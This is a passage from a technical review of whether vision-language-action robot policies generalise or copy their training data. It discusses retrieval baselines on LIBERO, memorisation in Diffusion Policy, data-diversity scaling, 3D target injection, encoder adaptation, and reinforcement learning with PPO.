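The constant τ controls how strongly the nearest frames dominate. The robot's next action chunk is the weighted average of the stored ones:

a = Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ

Take three neighbours and τ = 0.1:

| Stored frame | Distance | Weight | Movement to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.67 | 4 cm |
| B | 0.2 | 0.24 | 6 cm |
| C | 0.3 | 0.09 | 10 cm |

The robot moves 5.0 cm to the right, since 0.67 × 4 + 0.24 × 6 + 0.09 × 10 is about 5.0. No demonstration contained that exact movement, so the method can produce a new movement that falls between the stored ones. But the robot can never move less than 4 cm or more than 10 cm here, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers being averaged.

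Averaging can also fail. For example, if half the neighbours pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action steers the robot straight into it. The full version of the method reduces this risk by giving less weight to neighbours whose actions differ from the main group's. It uses 13 neighbours and repeats the search at every control step.

Grachev and colleagues compared this lookup with nine publicly available VLAs on LIBERO and on 420 altered scenes from LIBERO-Plus. Some of the success rates, in per cent, are:

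| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus variants |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 91.7 | 82.4 |
| π0.5 | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5 | 82.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9 | 80.2 |
| X-VLA | 94.5 | 64.5 |
| π0 | 71.9 | 42.9 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6 | 25.7 |

In the altered scenes, the lookup beat seven of the nine VLAs and lost less of its original success than any of them. The researchers tested the public versions of the models without changing them, and some did worse than their developers had reported. π0, for example, scored 71.9% on LIBERO here and 94.2% in other tests, so the lookup's higher score means little. The comparison with π0.5 is more informative. The three-point gap between the lookup and π0.5 in the altered scenes could be due to chance.

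The lookup needs many demonstrations and a good measure of similarity. Its LIBERO score fell to 77.4% with 10% of the demonstrations, and to 57.2% when it compared raw pixels instead of embeddings. Copying only the nearest demonstration gave 78.6%, so part of the lookup's success comes from combining several examples.

Without the instruction, it scored 99.6% on the Object suite and 8.8% on Goal, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's scores. A high score on the Object suite is therefore not evidence that a policy follows instructions.

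### Where the lookup falls behind

The results for individual changes are more useful than the averages. The table gives success in per cent, based on 60 variants for each kind of change.

| What changes | Lookup | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Background textures | 97 | 93 |
| Lighting | 92 | 100 |
| Image noise | 92 | 83 |
| Wording of the instruction | 98 | 92 |
| Camera position | 73 | 68 |
| Robot's starting pose | 58 | 78 |
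| Layout of objects | 67 | 83 |

A new tablecloth probably makes the current image differ from all the stored ones by a similar amount, so the nearest frames stay much the same. A policy may therefore succeed on an unfamiliar background pattern just by finding the most similar demonstration, without separating the object from the pattern.

π0.5 did better where the robot had to move differently. With a new starting pose or layout, it succeeded in about 97 of 120 attempts, against 75 for the lookup, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. π0.5 may have learned something about how to adapt its movements that averaging stored chunks doesn't provide. Its pretraining on other robot data could also have helped, since the lookup had only LIBERO to draw on.

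Grachev and colleagues acknowledge that LIBERO's many demonstrations per task may favour retrieval, and that most LIBERO-Plus changes leave the correct movements largely unchanged. Within those limits, the study shows that a policy can pass the benchmark by retrieval, so a high score is poor evidence of any ability beyond that.

That doesn't mean π0.5 or any other VLA works by lookup, because different methods can get the same score. A calculator and a table of square roots can both give the square root of 50, and a tester can tell them apart only by trying a number that isn't in the table.

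The lookup does generalise, but only in deciding which situations are alike. ResNet-18 had learned from a large collection of photographs which differences between images matter, and the method did much worse without it. The lookup can't work out a movement outside the range of its stored examples.

### Do the models copy their training data?

To look for copying more directly, Grachev and colleagues compared the action chunks of eight VLAs with the predictions of a simpler lookup, which averages the actions from the eight most similar frames in the same task. They measured agreement by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the prediction is no better than always guessing the average action. R² was 0.78 for demonstrations they had kept out of the lookup's memory and ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 for the VLAs. Five of the eight VLAs agreed with the lookup more closely than those demonstrations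 did.

The models' actions were also closer to the nearest training chunk than the unseen demonstrations were, with a median squared difference 0.62 to 0.99 times as large.

This looks like copying, but a policy that had learned the task well would produce similar numbers. Human demonstrations contain random variation, and a trained policy smooths much of it out. Suppose each demonstrated action is the typical action plus variation with variance σ². The average of eight demonstrations then has a variance of σ²/8 around the typical action. The expected squared differences from that average are

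new human demonstration: σ² + σ²/8 = 9σ²/8

policy that always outputs the typical action: σ²/8

The policy is nine times closer to the average than a person would be, even though it has stored no demonstrations. Agreement with the lookup in familiar scenes is therefore not enough to tell whether a policy is copying or has learned. A test in which the nearest demonstrations give the wrong movement could distinguish the two.

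The team also replaced ResNet-18 with the vision-language models inside the VLAs, taken before and after training on LIBERO. In the altered scenes, the lookup did better with the trained version for seven of the eight models that training had changed. Four VLAs did worse than a lookup that used their own internal features. For example, the lookup scored 74.0% with π0-FAST's features, while π0-FAST itself scored 25.7%. The features evidently contained information that the complete policy failed to turn into good actions.

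Before running a robot, researchers can estimate how well a lookup would do with Local Action Consistency, or LAC, a measure that Grachev and colleagues introduced. For one frame, it is

LAC = 1 − (mean squared action difference from the k nearest frames) / (mean squared action difference from all frames of the same task)

If the average difference is 2 for the nearest frames and 10 for all frames of the task, LAC is 0.8. A value near 1 means that similar-looking situations require similar actions, which is when a lookup works best. Across different sets of image features, LAC correlated at 0.78 with the lookup's success rate. It identified one badly damaged set but didn't reliably rank sets of similar quality. When the researchers adjusted the ResNet-18 features to increase LAC, the simpler lookup's success rate rose from 88.7% to 93.0%.

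### Diffusion Policy with 30 demonstrations

Stronger evidence of copying comes from a smaller policy. Diffusion Policy produces an action sequence by starting from random numbers and gradually removing the noise. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained it on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. They then compared the robot's movements with the training movements by the score

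S = 1 − d(r, 1) / d(1, 2)

where d(r, 1) is the distance between the robot's path and the closest training path, and d(1, 2) is the distance between that path and the second closest. If the two training paths are 10 cm apart, a robot that follows the closest one to within 1 cm scores 0.9. One that goes halfway between them scores 0.5.

When the cup was between training positions, the robot closely followed one of the four neighbouring training paths. A policy that had learned how the cup's position determines the movement should have produced an intermediate path. The robot can still grasp the cup by following a neighbouring path if its gripper opens wide enough to cover the error, so the success rate alone might have suggested that the policy had generalised to new positions.

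Unfamiliar objects near the cup didn't produce new movements either. Even when He and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced an action sequence very close to one from training. The robot's movements did not become erratic, though its wrist camera may still have provided some useful images.

They then built an explicit lookup table for the same task. With the cup in its training positions, the table matched Diffusion Policy's 100% success while using 0.34% of the computing time and 0.85% of the memory. It can also detect when the nearest stored example is too different from the current input and stop the robot. Diffusion Policy has no such check and continues with a familiar movement.

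These results come from one task and a network that typically has over 100 million parameters, so the policy had ample capacity to memorise 30 demonstrations. He and colleagues expect that larger datasets may lead to real generalisation, but they did not test this. Their findings apply most directly to policies trained from scratch on a few dozen demonstrations, and much less to a VLA trained on thousands of hours of data.

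### Evidence from inside the networks

A VLA's internal state might reveal whether it is replaying a movement. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the researchers recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it into the last two layers of the action module during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's actions were closer to those of the recorded task. The researchers interpret this as evidence of motor programs tied to fixed coordinates.

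The team repeated the test on a physical arm and moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. With the inserted activity, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts. However, a policy that locates objects properly would probably do the same. Once it has found the object, its late layers need to represent where the arm should go, and the researchers copied that information from before the object was moved.

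In the more relevant control condition, without any inserted activity, the same policy went to the object's new position. It could therefore use its cameras to adjust its movement by at least 10 cm, which a policy replaying a fixed movement could not have done.

Other researchers look for individual features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something identifiable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that some features correspond to general movements or meanings and others to particular training episodes. Training on small datasets strengthened the memorised features, while larger datasets favoured the general ones. A single VLA can therefore contain both kinds, and which kind controls the robot may vary with the situation.

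### When the training data are private

Researchers can't find the nearest demonstration without access to the demonstrations, which the developers of most industrial VLAs keep private. Physical Intelligence says it trained π0.7 on data from many different robots, from people, and from episodes that robots collected by running various policies.

Which training data overlaps with the test also matters. Overlap with web images weakens a claim that the model can recognise new objects, while overlap with robot data also weakens a claim that it can handle them. Videos of people fall in between, since they show how hands move but not the commands a robot needs.

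Developers can search their training data for similar examples and publish what they find. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the π0.7 team searched for air fryers and found only two relevant episodes. The model failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own but succeeded when a person coached it step by step. Such a count is more useful than the word "unseen" because readers can judge how much two episodes might have helped, although the search may have missed others.

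Researchers can also test a model on material that didn't exist when its developers trained it. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) uses scenes from DROID to test models that generate videos of robots. One proprietary model, Veo-3.1-Fast, may have been trained on DROID, so *RoboTrustBench* also tested it on 30 cases from a dataset released after the model. Its scores on the two sets of cases differed by at most 0.032 on five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that familiarity with DROID wasn't the main reason for the results.

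Test material created after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data, but it may closely resemble material that was. *RoboGaze* (2026), which tests how well AI models find faults in robot videos, includes clips generated after the release of every model it tests. The paper acknowledges that the clips' starting images came from public datasets, so a model might still recognise the layout of a scene. Similarly, a mug made in December 2026 may look just like one from 2020. Using test objects with unusual shapes and newly generated patterns would reduce this problem.

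A distance measure would show how new a test really is. For a test image x and training images xᵢ, developers could report

D(x) = minᵢ d(x, xᵢ)

and compare it with the same distance for recordings that they had kept out of training. If the test images are no farther from the training data than those recordings, the test is hardly out-of-distribution. Developers could publish these distances beside each result without releasing any images.

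The choice of d matters, because the lookup scored very differently with pixels than with embeddings. A striped mug may be far from every training image by a measure that responds to surface patterns but close to some by one that responds to shape. Reporting both distances would help readers see what was new. For movements, developers could measure how far the successful action sequence was from those in the most similar training scenes.

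Grachev and colleagues recommend reporting a lookup's score beside every VLA's score. A developer with private data could do this too, but would have to search many more frames. Sampling 100,000 hours of recordings twice a second would produce 720 million frames, over 5,000 times as many as in the LIBERO study. If the lookup also completed the test, the VLA's success would be weak evidence of generalisation. If the lookup failed, the VLA's success would be stronger evidence, but only if the lookup's features were good enough to find the relevant demonstrations.

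## What makes policies better on unfamiliar objects and patterns?

Augmenting images and protecting pretrained knowledge can both make a policy rely less on irrelevant cues. Researchers have also tried recording more varied demonstrations, giving the policy its target's location, adjusting how it processes images using one new demonstration, and training it with reinforcement learning. Each of these methods has produced large gains in controlled comparisons. But in many of the tests, training had already included the test objects or the kind of change being tested, so not every gain shows that a policy handles unfamiliar objects or patterns better.

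### More variety or more demonstrations?

When the bottles and tables vary across demonstrations, a bottle's colour or its distance from a mark on the table no longer predicts the right action, so the policy has to rely on features that all the bottles share.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares the benefit of such variety with the benefit of recording more demonstrations. The researchers used hand-held grippers to demonstrate pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad. For each task, they recorded over 110 usable demonstrations in each of 32 places, with different objects in every place.

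The researchers trained Diffusion Policy on parts of this dataset and tested each version in eight new places, with two new sets of objects in each. Testers scored each step of the task out of three points without knowing which version was running. The table shows the average score as a share of the maximum. A "pair" is one place with its own objects.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
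|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pairs | about 900 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 pairs | about 900 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 32 pairs | about 900 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 32 pairs | about 3,600 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over four times as many pairs raised the scores by 0.22 and 0.31, while recording four times as many demonstrations of the same 32 pairs raised them by only 0.03 and 0.05. The researchers recommend about 50 demonstrations per pair for tasks of this difficulty.

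They also found that the remaining gap, g = 1 − score, shrinks roughly as a power of the number of pairs, N. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the published mouse scores gives

g ≈ 1.26 · N^(−0.68)

Each doubling of the number of pairs, N, cuts the remaining gap between the score and 1 by about 38%, because 2^(−0.68) is about 0.62. A score of 0.99, where the gap g is 0.01, therefore requires roughly 1,200 pairs. The paper's own figure is 1,191.

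That prediction is very uncertain. It extrapolates to 37 times as many pairs as the largest dataset had, based on six points that don't lie on a straight line. For one pair, the formula gives a gap of 1.26, although the gap can't exceed 1. Going from 16 to 32 pairs removed 62% of the gap, much more than the 38% the formula predicts, so reaching the target might take far fewer pairs. But some failures may persist however much the data vary, in which case no number of pairs would be enough. The formula omits a minimum gap because six points were too few to estimate one.

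The policies handled new objects better than new places. After training with eight sets of objects in one place, they scored about 0.8 with new objects there. After training with one set of objects in eight places, they scored 0.69 and 0.60 in new places.

The method also worked on two other tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. With 32 environment-object pairs and 50 demonstrations of each, success rates across all four tasks ranged from 85% to 92.5% in new places with new objects. The new objects were still bottles, mice, towels and chargers, and training had varied the objects and surroundings in the same ways. Colours, shapes, surfaces and lighting all changed together, so the results don't show how much training on varied patterns helps.

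The policy needed a pretrained image encoder as well as varied demonstrations. Fine-tuning an encoder pretrained on other pictures gave a pouring score of 0.90, while training one from scratch on the same demonstrations gave 0.03.

### When variety doesn't help

The researchers recommend using one set of objects per place, because once there were 16 places, adding more sets in the same place no longer helped. This makes sense for a policy with a single task. In a dataset with many tasks, giving each room its own task would risk the kind of shortcut that Xing and colleagues found, so collectors would need to record several tasks in each room and repeat tasks across rooms.

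*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) distinguishes three other kinds of variety. Policies improved along a power law as tasks became more varied. Models pretrained on good data from one type of robot transferred efficiently to others, so data from many types were not essential. Variety among the people giving demonstrations could make learning harder, partly because they moved at different speeds. If two people approach the same mug at different speeds, the image doesn't show which speed the policy should copy.

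Variety therefore seems most useful when it changes things the policy should ignore and leaves the right action predictable. It also has to include the situations the robot will meet. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) likewise states that diversity often matters more than the number of trajectories, but adds that many different tasks don't guarantee coverage of the physical interactions a robot will face. For example, a dataset could contain hundreds of tasks but hardly any slippery objects.

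### Telling the policy where the object is

A policy that has memorised where a can usually stands might do better if another program gave it the can's actual location. In *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point*, Tsai, Jhang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of giving a policy this information.

Their method starts with one pixel on the target, at image coordinates u and v. A depth camera measures the distance z at that pixel, and the camera's calibration converts the result into a position in the robot's coordinates:

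p = R · z · K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ + t

K describes the lens, while R and t describe the camera's orientation and position. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a point that appears 120 pixels to the right of the image centre at a depth of 0.5 m is 120 × 0.5 / 600 = 0.1 m to the right of the camera's axis.

The program then subtracts the gripper's position from p to get the direction and distance the gripper has to travel. A small two-layer network encodes this displacement and feeds it directly into the module that generates the actions. Once the object has risen by more than a centimetre, the program changes p to the destination.

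Tsai and colleagues added this to π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 and tested both on two LIBERO-PRO suites. Task changes required a different object or destination in a familiar scene, and position changes moved the objects. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Policy | Task changes | Position changes |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 37.3 | 47.0 |
| π0.5 with the 3D point | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31.2 | 28.1 |
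| GR00T N1.6, pixel coordinates in the instruction | 42.5 | 31.7 |
| GR00T N1.6, target marked in the image | 40.3 | 30.4 |
| GR00T N1.6, 3D coordinates in the instruction | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| GR00T N1.6 with the 3D point | 77.5 | 60.2 |

All the GR00T N1.6 variants with extra information received the same target, so most of the difference between them came from the target's format and how it entered the network. A policy that receives coordinates as text must learn how the numbers relate to the arm's motion, whereas the displacement already has the same geometry as the actions.

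Training on more tasks helped less than adding the 3D point. Increasing the number of training tasks from 20 to 69 raised the ordinary GR00T N1.6's score from 3.4% to 28.1% under position changes, but only from 28.9% to 31.2% under task changes. With the 3D point and just 20 tasks, the model scored 41.5% and 62.0%, respectively.

### What if the object isn't recognised?

In simulation, the pixel comes from the simulator's outline of the correct object, so recognition never fails. For tests on a physical arm, Tsai and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model, without further training. From the instruction and a camera image, it returned one point for the object and one for the destination. π0.5's success rose from 32.5% to 78.8% under task changes and from 27.5% to 61.3% under position changes, with 80 attempts per condition.

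Qwen3-VL-4B pointed correctly in nearly all attempts, so the physical test provides little evidence about recognition errors. The simulated noise test doesn't cover them either, because the point moved at random but always stayed on the correct object. In that test, GR00T N1.6's average success fell from 68.9% to 59.3%.

A point on the wrong object would probably send the robot to that object, because the policy is trained to follow the point. The request to Qwen3-VL-4B also requires exactly two points and gives the model no way to report that an object is missing. If someone asked for a funnel and the model didn't recognise it, the robot might pick up a cup instead. A practical system would need to let the model decline to give a point, so that the robot could stop or ask.

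The physical tests also used only objects and destinations from the robot's other training tasks. Only their position or their combination with the instruction and scene was new. The 3D point could plausibly help a robot reach an unfamiliar striped mug if the vision-language model recognises it. But the point doesn't include the handle's shape or the mug's weight, so the policy would still need to determine how to grip it.

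Even with a correct point, a policy can still repeat what it learned in training. In one task, GR00T N1.6 failed all ten attempts to put an object in a bowl, putting it instead on the nearby plate used in training. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat a wide area around the plate as the destination.

### Adjusting vision with one demonstration

In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that a visual change often leaves a VLA's ability to control movement intact but distorts the information it receives from its image encoder. They tried to correct that information while leaving the rest of the model, π0.5, unchanged.

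Their simplest method adjusts the encoder's output. The encoder represents each patch of an image as a list of 2,048 numbers, F, and the correction is

F′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

The symbol ⊙ means each number in F has its own multiplier, and β adds an offset to each. If a new camera angle halves one of the numbers, a γ of 1 doubles it back to its original value. The same γ and β apply to every patch and every image, so there are only 4,096 values to learn.

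A second method changes the encoder's internal layers by adding the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, W′ = W + BA. A rank-16 correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix needs 32,000 values instead of a million. In total, this method trains 4.7 million values, compared with 467 million for a similar adjustment of the whole model.

Both methods learn from one demonstration per task, recorded under the new visual conditions. The table shows success rates (%) on altered LIBERO scenes.

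| Version of π0.5 | Camera | Lighting | Textures | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Encoder output adjusted | 87.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Encoder layers adjusted | 90.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 94.6 |
| Whole model adjusted | 90.3 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.5 |

Nearly all the improvement is in the camera column. Unfamiliar floor and wall textures hardly affected π0.5 even without the method, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the method helps with patterns that do cause failures.

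### Is spatial modelling the weak part?

Li and colleagues divide a VLA into "spatial modelling", done by the image encoder, and "physical modelling", done by the language model and action module. They conclude that failures under new camera angles come mainly from spatial modelling. The best evidence is that adjusting 4,096 values recovered 39 percentage points, almost as much as adjusting the whole model. This shows that the later parts of π0.5 could clearly produce suitable actions once their input changed.

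That doesn't prove the encoder was at fault. The encoder may have represented the new view accurately, while the action module had learned how image positions relate to arm movements for only one camera. Changing the encoder's output could also compensate for the action module's weakness.

Researchers could separate these explanations by freezing the encoder and making an equally small adjustment to the later parts. Li and colleagues tested added trainable tokens, which act on the input to the later parts. This version averaged 75.1% across the four kinds of change, compared with 83.6% for the model without adaptation. Other small adjustments to the later parts might work better.

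The mathematical argument doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that the lost performance comes only from changes in the visual features. Under that assumption, it shows that a suitable correction to those features can restore the policy's behaviour.

The conclusion also applies only to purely visual changes. Correcting the visual features can't give the policy a movement it never learned, such as a new grip for a much wider mug.

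These results measure adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation, because π0.5 trains on the new view before the test. Its zero-shot score with new cameras was 48.5% (first row). A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus scored 65.2% on the same camera test, under a harder condition than the adapted π0.5 because it had no demonstrations from the new views.

Recording one demonstration per task still takes little work, and it could be useful when a factory moves a camera. In a home, though, someone would have to demonstrate every chore again. A stronger test would adapt the policy with one chore and then try the others from the same camera, to see whether the correction also works on tasks that weren't demonstrated. On a physical arm, the adapted policy completed five tasks from a new viewpoint, but Li and colleagues don't report success rates.

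### Practising for rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy makes its own attempts, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The robot can therefore practise recovering from mistakes that don't appear in any demonstration.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared the two approaches on OpenVLA. A simulated arm had to put an object on a plate. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. The researchers used PPO, a standard method that maximises

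E[min(rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)]

Here rₜ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and Aₜ estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further benefit. This limit prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the policy too much.

The imitation policy was trained on 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program. Using more, up to 64,000, didn't improve its results with either familiar or unseen objects and tables, which again suggests that increasing the quantity of demonstrations alone stops helping. The other policy was trained on 140 demonstrations and then by trial and error with PPO. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show how much of its original success each policy kept.

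| Test | Imitation | PPO | Kept, imitation | Kept, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Unseen table surfaces | 71.9 | 84.4 | 92 | 90 |
| Strong texture overlay | 55.7 | 63.0 | 71 | 67 |
| Unseen object | 45.3 | 71.4 | 58 | 76 |
| Two unseen objects, one requested | 29.7 | 57.8 | 38 | 62 |
| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 | 43 | 85 |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 | 37 | 79 |

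PPO helped greatly with unseen objects, but mostly after the robot had grasped them. With one unseen object, PPO raised the rate of successful grasps only from 82% to 88%. The robot kept a continuous grasp in 72% of attempts after imitation learning and 83% after PPO. If every success included a continuous grasp, the share of attempts with such a grasp that ended in success rose from about 63% to 86%. In one example, the imitation policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

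PPO didn't make the policy less sensitive to visual patterns. The PPO-trained policy scored higher than the imitation-trained one on unseen tables and texture overlays, but it had also started higher, and it lost at least as large a share of its success. Under the strong overlay, the robot grasped the object slightly less often after PPO (80%) than after imitation (84%), though the difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a policy robust to visual variation beyond what its training scenes contain. That makes sense, because neither the reward nor the imitation loss penalises a policy for relying on an irrelevant cue that works throughout training.

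Both policies had trained on 16 objects and 16 tables, so the unseen objects and tables were new examples of a kind of variation they had already seen. The texture overlay was a new but artificial kind of variation. Software blended a pattern into the image of the object, plate and arm, and changed the pattern's crop and size at every step, so the result looked quite unlike a mug with painted stripes.

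The new starting poses and moved objects were also absent from the training scenes. PPO's large gains there are better evidence of generalisation, although its exploration had moved the arm through a wider range of positions than the planner's demonstrations. Those demonstrations may also vary less than human ones, which could make imitation look worse than it would with human data.

### Where reinforcement learning falls short

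Liu and colleagues found that GRPO and DPO, two methods popular for training language models, did worse than PPO on the same task.

PPO can also leave a policy weak under visual changes, and more specific training can help. In *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026), π0.5 trained with PPO averaged 46.25% across unseen table textures, lighting, target poses and clutter. Adding training objectives meant to improve visual robustness raised this to 62.87%. The same additions raised OpenVLA's average from 77.90% to 87.00%.

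Reinforcement learning may also narrow a policy's behaviour. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) reports that a policy's attempts became more alike overall during this training, although the successful ones became less alike. It argues that earlier studies paid too little attention to how the range of successful behaviour affects generalisation. A robot that can pick up a mug in several ways can try another if an unfamiliar handle rules one out.

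Liu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where a program can detect success and reset the scene. Practice on physical robots needs another way to do both. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model trained on varied robot data, human videos and simulation, with a final stage of reinforcement learning. The model averaged 76.9% success in out-of-distribution tests on physical ALOHA robots, which have two arms. That average doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the varied data. To measure what reinforcement learning added, researchers would need to run the same physical tests just before and after that stage.
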